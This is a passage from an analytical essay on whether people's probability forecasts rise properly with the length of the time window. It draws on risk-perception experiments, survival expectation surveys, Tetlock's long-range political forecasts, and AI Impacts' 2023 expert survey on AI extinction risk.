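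It is uncertain how much of this skill would carry over to forecasts for 2100. Kokotajlo notes that the organisers chose the tournament's questions so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters had hundreds of chances to learn how three extra months change a probability of 15%, but no such practice with seventy extra years and a probability of 1%.

### Small risks that add up

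Even people who notice the window may not be able to work out how it changes the probability. If a contraceptive fails for 5% of its users each year, a couple who rely on it for ten years have about a 40% chance of at least one failure, which few people would work out by intuition.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein studied a similar problem with seat belts in 1978. About one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A person who drives for fifty years makes about 40,000 trips, which gives them about a 1% chance of being killed and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. The researchers gave one group of students the single-trip figures and another group the lifetime figures. Fewer than 10% of the first group said the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the second group expected to use them more.

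Both groups had learned about the same danger, so the choice of figures would have made little difference if the students had converted the risk per trip into a lifetime risk themselves. In 2006, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found the same pattern for floods. People who read the chance of a flood over a long period, such as thirty years, thought a house was in more danger than people who read the chance for a single year.

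Unlike in the Assad test, the researchers in these experiments had already calculated the probability for each period, and participants only had to react to it. Participants reacted more strongly to larger probabilities, but they failed to work out the probability for a period they hadn't seen. A person who has settled on a small annual chance of an AI catastrophe may therefore give too low an answer for 2100, even if she pays close attention to the date.

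A shorter period can also make a danger feel greater. In 2004 Chandran and Menon found that people thought themselves more at risk from a disease when they read that it strikes a significant number of people "every day" than when they read "every year". This may be partly sensible, because a significant number every day adds up to far more people over a year. But they also found that the daily wording made the danger seem closer and more concrete. If asking about the next five years had the same effect for AI, people would give higher near-term estimates, and the difference between their estimates for near and distant horizons would shrink. That is speculative, since Chandran and Menon studied illness and asked about feelings of risk as well as its likelihood.

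### Seeing several windows side by side

People respond more to a quantity when they can compare it with another. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary (separate evaluation) offered $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both (joint evaluation) offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

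The reversal makes sense because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. The second dictionary gives them a comparison. Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with birds the same way, since 20,000 and 200,000 both sound like a lot of dead birds until someone sees the numbers together. Similarly, someone who reads the year 2100 without another date to compare it with may know that it is a long way off but have no obvious way to convert that into percentage points.

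Even then, people's responses are often much too small. In *Frozen by stress*, Li, Liu and Li (2019) asked each of 248 people what they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. On average they offered $51.80 for five and $58.53 for ten, 13% more for twice as many. A buyer may reasonably value the second five less, and the survey capped offers at $100, so we shouldn't expect the price to double. People who reported less stress in their lives offered 22% more for the larger set, while those who reported more stress offered only 4% more. Li and colleagues measured stress rather than causing it, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

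Side-by-side questions don't guarantee consistent answers either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked 199 people to rate how expensive a hotel room was at $138 and at $344. About one in eight rated the cheaper room as more expensive, probably through carelessness. The researchers excluded these people, leaving 174. This is common in online research, but it can make those who remain look more sensitive to quantity than the original group was. The same would happen in a survey about AI if the investigators removed everyone who gave a lower probability for a longer horizon.

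Asking people for side-by-side answers may prompt them to be consistent rather than reveal what they really think. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1982 that, in experiments on intuition, asking the same person about several versions of a question is liable to create the effect that the experiment is supposed to test. A respondent who gives probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100 on the same form can see that the date is supposed to matter, and may raise each later answer a little for that reason alone.

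Boyle disagrees, at least about payments. In a later foreword to the bird study, he argues that showing people a single level of harm holds them to a stricter standard than any shop does, because shoppers can normally compare the alternatives before choosing. A similar argument could apply to forecasts. People who haven't compared 2050 with 2100 may not yet have an opinion about the difference. Comparing the two is a normal way to form one, and doesn't seem to make it less sincere.

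But comparing options doesn't necessarily make people's opinions more accurate. Boyle reports that people are more sensitive to the amount of harm when a survey lets them compare several levels. He also cites evidence that these surveys may lead people to overstate what they would pay by more than surveys that show only one level. Similarly, a set of forecasts could rise sensibly from one horizon to the next even if all of them are far too high.

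Comparison can also change which considerations people use. Kahneman and colleagues asked people how much satisfaction they would get from helping with one of two problems: damage to coral reefs, or a rise in a type of cancer among the elderly. When each problem came first, the reefs got an average rating of 3.54 and the cancer 2.84. When people rated the cancer after the reefs, its average rose to 4.18. The cancer seemed a minor public health problem on its own, but comparing it with the reefs reminded people that they put human health before ecology. It is hard to say which rating was their real opinion, because they had reasons for both.

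The size of the increase may be more informative than its existence. Kahneman and colleagues found that when people see a quantity vary, they tend to treat it as one more feature to add. In an unpublished study, Kahneman and Ritov told people that an animal's population had fallen by a certain percentage, varying both the animal's popularity and the size of the decline. A larger decline raised people's contributions by about the same number of dollars whether the animal was popular or not. If people's concern had depended on how many animals were lost, a larger decline should have raised contributions more for popular animals.

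Lengthening the window shouldn't add the same amount to every probability. With a constant hazard, doubling it raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, and a probability of 10% to 19%. A forecaster who adds, say, three percentage points in both cases has noticed the longer window but hasn't worked out its effect. Kahneman and colleagues didn't test forecasts, so this is only a guess about how their finding might carry over. The guess can be checked when the same person gives probabilities for several risks over the same horizons. If her answers for AI, pandemics and asteroids all rise by the same few points between 2050 and 2100, she is probably adjusting them for the sake of appearances, because someone with a view of when each danger comes would give increases of different sizes.

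AI Impacts' randomised wordings produce separate evaluations, while a tournament that asks each participant about 2030, 2050 and 2100 produces joint ones. A researcher could get both from the same people by first asking about one randomly chosen horizon, then revealing the others after they answer. The first answers would show how much people respond to the length of the window without seeing other horizons, and any revisions would show how much seeing them changed the estimates.

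## Long-range judgments that can be checked against what happened

Even a perfectly run experiment on AI catastrophe wouldn't show how much people's probabilities should rise with the horizon. Researchers can check this for some other events for which people have given probabilities over several horizons. They know how many people of a given age die within ten years, and by 2022 they knew which countries had tested nuclear weapons in the previous 25 years.

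### How long people expect to live

In late 2010, interviewers in four Indian states gave ten beans and a plate to people aged 45 and over. Each bean placed on the plate stood for one chance in ten. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* (Delavande, Lee and Menon, 2017) reports how 467 people answered questions covering the next one, five and ten years. About half, chosen at random, estimated their chance of being alive at the end of each period, and the rest estimated their chance of dying within it.

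On average, people gave themselves a 65% chance of surviving one year, 61% for five years and 55% for ten. These estimates fall as the horizon lengthens, as they should, but by far too little. The implied chance of dying rises from 39% over five years to 45% over ten, a horizon elasticity of about 0.2. Life tables, which show how likely people of each age are to die, put the chance at 16% over five years and 32% over ten, an elasticity of 1. People were much too pessimistic about the next five years and somewhat too pessimistic about the next ten.

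Between 22% and 27% of them, depending on which two periods we compare, also broke monotonicity by giving themselves a better chance of being alive after the longer period than after the shorter one. They did this even though the interviewers had just taught the rule. In a practice question, 21% had thought themselves less likely to go to the market within two weeks than within two days. After an explanation, only 20 people out of 447 still did. The lesson may even have confused people who then heard the questions about being alive, because the interviewers had told them to use more beans for a longer period, and the chance of being alive falls as the period gets longer.

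Lack of schooling explains little of this. Of the people who got the market question wrong, 54% had never been to school, compared with 46% of the whole sample. Delavande and colleagues put the rate of such violations among older Americans at about 23%.

The wording of the questions also affected the estimates. Among people asked about dying, the average estimated chance of death rose from 36% over one year to 50% over ten. Among those asked about being alive, it rose only from 33% to 39%. Surveys about AI normally ask whether a catastrophe will happen, not whether the world will avoid one, so their wording is like that of the questions about dying, which produced the larger increase.

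### Too gloomy about 75, too hopeful about 85

The Health and Retirement Study has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years since 1992, and has asked them how likely they are to live to 75 and to 85. For a 65-year-old, those ages are ten and twenty years away. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (Elder 2007) compares the survey answers with life tables. The table shows the figures as chances of dying, and adds the twenty-year chance that a constant hazard would imply, starting from the average ten-year answer.

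| People aged 65 | Die before 75 | Die before 85 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 33% | 52% | 0.65 |
| Constant hazard | 33% | 55% | 0.74 |
| Life tables | 22% | 62% | 1.50 |

Economists call this pattern flatness bias: people underestimate their chance of reaching nearer ages and overestimate their chance of reaching distant ones. These 65-year-olds did take the horizon into account, and their average answers would be about right if the risk of dying were the same every year. But they overlooked how quickly that risk grows with age. For a typical American man in 1992, the chance of dying within a year rose from less than 2% at 65 to more than 12% at 85.

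Elder checked this for each person. If the yearly risk of dying were constant, a 65-year-old's chance of living twenty more years would be the square of the chance of living ten. Of 817 people, 46% gave a twenty-year chance at least as high as the square of their ten-year chance, which implies that their yearly risk of dying would stay the same or fall as they aged.

The distance to the target age can't explain the bias by itself. People in their early fifties were too pessimistic about reaching 75, while people in their early sixties were too optimistic about reaching 85, although both groups were 21 to 25 years from the target age.

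Elder also followed older people to see how many survived. Those aged 85 to 89 gave themselves a 31% chance of living to 100, but only 9% were still alive eleven years later. Those aged 65 to 69 gave themselves a 54% chance of reaching 80, and 71% were alive after eleven years, though most had not yet turned 80.

In *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues (2021) call this difference between younger and older respondents "flatness bias". Their respondents all judged a period of 11 to 15 years, so the results show that answers respond too little to the size of the true probability. Responding too little to the length of the window is a separate problem, but the two can have the same effect because a longer window usually means a larger probability.

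### Why the answers are too flat

Researchers disagree about the cause. Grevenbrock and colleagues attribute part of the bias to weaker cognitive ability, which lowers survival estimates by about 5 percentage points at age 65 and raises them by about 5 at age 85. Optimism adds about 10 points at both ages, so it can't explain why the error changes with age. A larger part of the change comes from a tendency that even the sharpest and least optimistic people share. It lowers estimates by 6 points at 65 and raises them by 15 at 85. This tendency could reflect inattention or rounding. It could also come partly from the scale, because someone whose true chance is close to zero can make a large error only upwards.

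In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle attribute errors in people's survival estimates to vivid causes of death. They surveyed about 4,500 Americans aged 28 to 78 and asked most of them about one randomly chosen horizon of one, two, five or ten years. In one example, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of surviving the next five years but puts it at 92.8%, overstating his chance of dying by a factor of twelve. A 68-year-old man makes the opposite mistake, believing he has an 82.4% chance of living another ten years when the true figure is 71.4%.

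Heimer and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking about, and people gave causes such as violence and natural disasters roughly half as much weight as illness and ageing, although unnatural causes account for only about one death in twenty. Younger people gave these causes more weight than older people did. People who were more pessimistic about their own survival also gave higher estimates of deaths in plane crashes, but not of the number of people struck by lightning, which is harder to picture. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a gloomy person might expect to die early and also overestimate deaths in plane crashes.

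Other studies have also found younger people too pessimistic about their survival. In *Mortality beliefs distorted*, Jarnebrant and Myrseth found that Germans and Americans forecast their life expectancy accurately but substantially overestimated their chance of dying before 50. *The effect of subjective life expectancy* describes Chinese people under 60 who underestimated their chance of survival, and suggests that people judge by how long their parents and grandparents lived. That would make them too pessimistic in a country where lives are getting longer, but it wouldn't explain why older people are too optimistic.

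Giving people the correct figures made little difference to their estimates. In 2006, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked some respondents how many out of 100 people their age would reach a certain age, told them the true number, and then asked again about their own chances. For every point by which the true number exceeded their guess, respondents under 65 raised their own estimate by about 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Heimer and colleagues gave half their respondents similar information, and it also had little effect on their survival estimates.

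Judging several horizons didn't help much either. A fifth of respondents in the *YOLO* survey judged all four, and their survival estimates were about 1.6 points higher than other respondents', but respondents as a whole were about 9 points too pessimistic.

Reasoning ability seems to matter more. Elder grouped people by their scores on tests of memory, general knowledge and arithmetic. The lowest-scoring group gave an average chance of 57% for reaching age 75 and 46% for reaching 85, while the highest-scoring group gave 70% and 47%. The high scorers therefore lowered their answers by about twice as many points for the extra ten years. They may live longer, but then they should also have given themselves a noticeably better chance of reaching 85.

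### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

Political forecasts over 25 years are much rarer than survival estimates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analyse a small set of them from two surveys, one of 13 forecasters in 1988 and one of 34 in 1997. Both surveys covered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. The forecasters judged how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

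The instructions told forecasters that a cumulative probability can never fall as the period gets longer. We therefore can't tell how many would have broken the rule without the reminder. We can compare their average answers with what happened. (Tetlock and colleagues don't calculate the averages or elasticities below, but both follow from their published figures.)

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Elasticity, 5 to 25 years |
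|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, average forecast | 6% | 10% | 17% | 0.67 |
| New nuclear powers, what happened | 2% | 10% | 12% | 1.00 |
| Border changes, average forecast | 7% | 11% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Border changes, what happened | 10% | 13% | 23% | 0.50 |

The forecasts rose too slowly with the time horizon for nuclear weapons and slightly too fast for borders. But the outcomes depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both surveys asked about them. Pakistan's 1998 test was the only one that counted towards the five-year figure, because the 1997 survey didn't ask about India, which tested in the same year.

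In a stricter test, Tetlock and colleagues took each five-year forecast, assumed that the danger stayed constant, and calculated what the same person should have said for 10 and 25 years. Among people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more, most answers for the longer periods were too low. Specialists on nuclear proliferation came closest to the calculated figures. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters stuck too closely to their first number.

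They also consider that the danger may not have been constant, but say that this doesn't apply to 1997 to 2022. That seems too confident. Four of the nine border changes came in the first five years, one in the next five and four in the last fifteen. We might expect this pattern if the researchers chose places that already had serious disputes.

The test also gives the wrong result for forecasters who are unsure whether a danger exists, since their answers should level off, as Maria's did. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and that such a programme would have a 40% chance of success in any five-year period. She should say 20% for five years and 46% for 25, but the constant-hazard formula would give 67% for 25 years.

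The answer scale can cause the opposite error, making forecasters seem to raise their answers too much for longer periods. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. A forecaster who saw a constant risk of 4% every five years would have to round it to 0% for five years, but would round the 25-year risk of about 18% to 20%. The formula can't produce that increase from a starting point of zero.

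### How accuracy changed with distance

Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the average score worsened from 0.03 to 0.07 for nuclear weapons and from 0.06 to 0.15 for borders.

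Part of this decline reflects the longer period rather than a loss of skill, because more events happen in it, which leaves more room for error. A simple rule that gave every case the true average rate for the period also got worse, from 0.02 to 0.10 for nuclear weapons and from 0.09 to 0.17 for borders. Forecasters on nuclear weapons did slightly worse than this rule over five years but better than it over 25. On borders they beat it over every period, but by a smaller relative margin at 25 years. The rule also had an unfair advantage, because it used rates that nobody could have known at the time.

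Specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters on nuclear weapons. For countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% and non-specialists 52%. For countries that did not, specialists gave 9% and non-specialists 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. For borders that changed within 25 years, they gave an average of 37%, slightly less than the 41% from non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is better understood than the causes of secession.

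They also extend their error curves to 50 and 100 years. If the curves held, forecasts about borders would, soon after the 50-year mark, be no better than always answering 50%, while specialists on nuclear weapons would still beat that baseline after a century. Each curve is based on only three horizons, all from one fairly calm stretch of history, so it is weak evidence about how well anyone can forecast 2100.

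### A danger with no base rate

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the closest question in the study to AI catastrophe, because nobody had used one in combat since 1945 and past frequencies were little help.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
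| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists' average rises about as much as a constant hazard would imply, since 5% per decade compounds to 40% over a century. At 13% per decade, the other forecasters' average should have reached about 75%, although the average for a group that disagrees a lot should rise more slowly. These averages are rough because there were only 11 specialists and 23 others.

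The specialists have the better record so far, because no nuclear war happened in the first 25 years. But a single nuclear war before 2007 would have given them the worse record. We also can't use their record to choose between the two groups' forecasts for the century, because those forecasts are almost the same.

People's general outlook had more influence on the longer forecasts. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the strength of this correlation rose from 0.55 for ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for hundred-year forecasts. Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 may likewise depend more on a person's general view of AI than estimates for 2030 do.

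Life tables show that an elasticity of 0.65 is too low for a 65-year-old's chance of dying. There is no such table for AI catastrophe, nor is there a list of past cases like the one for nuclear proliferation. An elasticity of 0.65 between 2050 and 2100 could therefore be too low, too high or about right, depending on when the danger comes.

The mistakes people make in predicting their own deaths could still affect their estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1% and, like the 65-year-olds, assumes that later years will be just as dangerous. Her estimate for catastrophe by 2100 would be about 17%. If she expects AGI in the 2040s and thinks most of the danger will come with it, that estimate would barely reflect her view of AI.

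Her 1% might also be too high. The 28-year-old in *YOLO* estimated a 0.6% chance of dying at about 7%, and people may overestimate a small chance of AI catastrophe in the same way. Their estimates would then rise too little with the time horizon because the near-term ones were too high, even if those for 2100 were reasonable. This would require the true near-term chance to be small, which we can't learn from the survival studies.

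## AI researchers asked about a century or about no period at all

In October 2023, AI Impacts gave AI researchers a test much like the one about the Assad regime. About half of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, with no period specified. About a quarter answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

The test was a small part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts had already run in 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the wording that specified a century was new in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), gives the fullest account of the results. An earlier version, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also gives the standard deviations, which measure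 how widely the answers spread.

| Wording | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 51% |

No researcher saw more than one of these questions.

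The third wording can't be used to measure the effect of the time horizon, because it changes the cause of the catastrophe as well as leaving out the period, but it does show how these researchers respond to a change of wording. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third question should get answers no higher than the first, yet its mean was 3.2 points higher. If the difference in wording had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. (Grace and colleagues don't report this test or the ones below, which use their published figures.) The much smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for the third question and 15.7% for the first.

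Naming loss of control as the cause should have lowered the estimates or left them unchanged. Instead it raised them, and it moved the mean by more than adding a 100-year limit did. Perhaps a specific story makes extinction easier to imagine, just as added detail made people think Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Or perhaps some researchers misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control.

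### Did the century make any difference?

The questions with and without a century specified produced the same median, 5%, which the website IFLScience misreported as the mean. The means were 1.8 percentage points apart, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie between −0.3 and +3.9 points. If specifying a century had no effect, about 9% of surveys this size would still show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other.

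The difference in the last column of the table is harder to explain by chance. The share of researchers who answered 10% or more was about six points lower when the question mentioned a century, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. This is no more than decent evidence, because comparing both the means and the shares gives two opportunities to find a difference. But the gap is in the direction that monotonicity requires, and some of the researchers probably did respond to the period.

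(The article's text describes these as people who answered "greater than" 10%, while a chart in the appendix has "10% or higher". The chart must be right. If 51% of the third group had answered more than 10%, their median would have been above 10%.)

The medians are equal despite this shift because so many people give round numbers. In the group with no period, 53% answered less than 10%, which kept the median at 5%. In the group asked about losing control, 49% did, and the median was 10%. So the median doubled in this comparison, where the shares differed by four points, but didn't change in the other, where they differed by six.

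The difference is clearer in the shares than in the means, but the difference in opinion could still be small. If specifying a century had led six researchers in a hundred to write 5% instead of 10%, the mean would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. Both the means and the shares are compatible with a small effect, and the means rule out a very large one.

### What people hear when there is no period

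The comparison assumes that a question with no period means "ever". Logically it does, since an extinction caused by AI in the year 3000 would still count. But a researcher filling in a survey may think only about her own lifetime or the next few decades, because people usually discuss AI over such periods. She would then be answering about a shorter horizon than someone who reads "within the next 100 years". Enough people like her would bring the two groups' answers together, or make the answers about the century higher, even if everyone who was given a period took its length into account.

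Earlier questions in the survey may also have brought the groups' answers closer together. Before the extinction question, all the researchers had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day and say how good or bad its effects would be for humanity "in the long run". AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers divided 100% among five outcomes, and the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. They had therefore all recently estimated the probability of much the same thing, with no end date, and anyone who repeated that number for the extinction question would have given the same answer whichever wording they saw.

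The researchers can't all have repeated their earlier answer, because the mean rose from 9% to between 14% and 19% when the survey asked about extinction directly. The rise is odd, because the earlier question also covered other extremely bad outcomes and assumed the technology would arrive, so most people should have given it the higher answer. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered their answers to the earlier question. Changing the form of the question moved the average by at least five points, at least twice as much as specifying a century did.

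### How much of the danger should fall after 2123?

A difference of 1.8 points looks small when one question covers a hundred years and the other covers all of time. If the yearly risk were constant, someone who answered 14.4% for the century would have to answer 100% when no period was given. Taken literally, the averages imply only about a 2% chance that a world which reaches 2123 without such a catastrophe will ever suffer one. Respondents might believe that the danger will pass, or they might not have thought about the period.

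The researchers' forecasts of AI progress can help us judge this. For several milestones, each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

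*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the data and reports more values from these curves. Under the original method, the chance reaches 80% in 2110 for all tasks, but not until 2843 for all occupations.

If a researcher thinks that the danger comes with the arrival of such machines and is the same whenever they arrive, the share of the danger that falls within the century should equal the share of possible arrivals that fall within it. The table shows what the mean for the century should have been on this assumption, given the 16.2% mean for the question with no period.

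| Danger arrives with | Chance of arrival by 2123 | Expected mean for the century | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can do every task | just over 80% | 13% or more | up to about 3 points |
| Machines that can do every occupation | just over 50% | 8% to 10% | about 6 to 8 points |
| Actual answers | | 14.4% | 1.8 points |

(The ranges depend on how many of the remaining futures ever contain such machines. If half of them never do, less of the danger is left for later centuries.)

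If the researchers had the first timeline in mind, their answers are about what they should be. If they had the second in mind, they assigned far too much of the risk to the century, and their answers to the two questions should have differed by much more than chance could hide.

It would be hard to argue that full automation is the better standard.

A catastrophe could happen before machines can do every human job, and the extinction question mentions only "future AI advances". The two timelines are also hard to reconcile. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the researchers put the two about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the people asked about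 full automation had first been asked about four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

The late timeline and the small gap could also both be reasonable. Suppose half of the researchers expect the machines by 2123 and put the risk at 30%, while the other half expect them later and put it at 5%. The averages would be 15% for the century and 17.5% with no period. Six sevenths of the average risk would fall before 2123, even though only half of the group expects the machines by then, because the researchers who expect them sooner also think they are more dangerous. The anonymised answers are public, so somebody could check whether the real researchers follow this pattern.

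The survey can't distinguish sensible researchers with the earlier timeline from researchers who ignored the century. The first group should produce a gap of zero to three points, and the second should produce none. The observed gap of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1, is consistent with either. The problem is that even the shorter horizon, a century, is so long that most of the danger on the earlier timeline would have passed before it ends.

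Asking about extinction within ten years and within forty would have been a much harder test of whether answers change with the period. Researchers who estimated the chance of machines doing every task gave an average of 18.3% for ten years and 54.6% for forty. If the danger begins when such machines exist, the estimate of extinction within ten years should be about a third of the estimate for forty. A comparison of two groups of 655 people would be very unlikely to miss a difference that large.

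### Two ways of asking for a date

Those averages come from only half of the people who forecast the milestone, because AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. In the fixed-years framing, researchers gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 in the question about every task). In the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one framing throughout.

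Researchers who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The answers should match, because a 50% chance within 20 years is the same forecast as a chance that reaches 50% in 20 years. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 found a difference in the same direction, and Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate.

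Adamczewski shows how far apart the answers are before anyone fits a curve to them. Asked about the job of retail salesperson, the median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do it by 2043. Among researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year. For machines that can do every task, the median answers were these:

| Framing | Median answers |
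|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |

The extinction question has the same format as the fixed-years questions, since it names a period (or none) and asks for a probability. The 2047 date combines answers from both framings. Researchers who answer in the fixed-years format expect the machines later, so they should leave somewhat more of the danger for the years after 2123 than the combined forecast suggests. This makes the small gap look a little less sensible, though still much less strange than it looks beside the forecast for full automation.

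No question in the survey required respondents to name the year by which the chance of an AI catastrophe would reach 5%. Such a question would be informative because respondents couldn't answer it without thinking about time. Some would presumably write "never", as some did for the milestones.

### The same researchers with two periods in view

The researchers gave different answers for different periods when a question included more than one. One question asked them to assume that machines could do every task, and then to estimate the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically as a result, for instance by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% for the first two years and 80% for the first thirty. The same people answered for both periods, since the question as AI Impacts prints it has two blanks, one under the other. Another question in the same form, about machines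 becoming vastly better than people at all professions, had medians of 10% and 60%.

The table shows these next to the average probabilities from the fixed-years questions, where each person also answered for several periods at once. The elasticities are calculated here from the published figures, and neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski calculated them.

| Event | Shorter period | Longer period | Elasticity |
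|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 18.3% in 10 years | 34.7% in 20 years | 0.92 |
| Machines can do every task | 34.7% in 20 years | 54.6% in 40 years | 0.65 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 6.0% in 10 years | 12.3% in 20 years | 1.03 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 12.3% in 20 years | 24.7% in 50 years | 0.76 |
| Dramatic speed-up of progress | 20% in 2 years | 80% in 30 years | 0.51 |
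| Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% in 2 years | 60% in 30 years | 0.66 |

We can't put the extinction question in this table because it has no period to divide by. The comparison is unfair to it in other ways too. Thirty years is fifteen times as long as two, and both periods are short enough for much to change between them. Respondents to the speed-up question also saw both periods together, which by itself tends to make answers differ. So the rise from 20% to 80% shows that AI researchers can take account of a period, but not whether they do so when they see only one.

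The questions about whether AI will be able to explain itself are a closer match because they were asked separately. The median researcher thought it unlikely (between 10% and 40%) that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. For 2043, the median researcher saw about an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The fifteen extra years may have raised the estimate, but the wording may account for part or all of the rise, because "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones.

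Some people gave probabilities that fell as time went on, even when they could see several periods at once. Grace and colleagues threw out 555 such sets of answers from 206 people, about 3% of the sets and 7% of the people. The Indian and American respondents who estimated their own survival made this mistake far more often. Some people seem to have misread the question. Of those who gave falling probabilities, 67 also gave answers to other questions that added up to exactly 100%, as if they were dividing a single total among separate periods. Grace and colleagues removed those answers too, so the averages in the table come from a slightly more consistent group than the one that took the survey.

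### Does 5% in a century mean at least 5% ever?

AI Impacts argues that the three wordings support each other. Part of its argument is that a 5% risk within a century implies a risk of at least 5% ever. Since the third group also gave at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, AI Impacts concludes that researchers as a whole must think the risk from all causes, over all time, is at least 5%.

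The first group's answers support this conclusion directly. AI Impacts assigned the groups at random, so the 1,321 people who were given no period can represent everyone who took the survey, and their median was 5%. The argument doesn't work in reverse. A median of 5% with no period wouldn't have shown that researchers expect a 5% risk this century, so we need the answers of the 655 people who were asked about the century.

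It is less clear that the agreement makes the figure more trustworthy. AI Impacts calls the finding robust because it survives changes in the question. But some changes should affect the answer, and if they don't, that may only show that people weren't reading closely. If every researcher had a fixed number in mind for "AI destroys humanity" and wrote it down under any wording, the medians would agree perfectly, but their agreement would be no evidence for the figure. Responses to the third wording give a real reason for this worry. The argument relies on people giving a specific cause no higher a probability than all causes together, but the group who saw the specific cause gave it a higher one.

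AI Impacts has a better reply to critics who suspect that people who write 5% really mean something far smaller. The suspicion comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to write a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many researchers also gave answers far above 5%, and those can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. This is a good defence of the median as a rough measure of concern, but it doesn't show that the median applies to a century rather than to some other period.

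### Surveys after 2023

Repeating both wordings across surveys would give a better test, because researchers' timelines change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean answer to the extinction question with no period hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. People who tie the danger to the machines' arrival should give steady answers to that question, since an earlier arrival doesn't by itself make an eventual catastrophe more likely. Their answers for the century should have risen a little, because more of the possible arrival dates fell within it. But people who always give the same number would also give steady answers to the question with no period, and AI Impacts can't distinguish the two groups because it didn't ask about a century in 2022.

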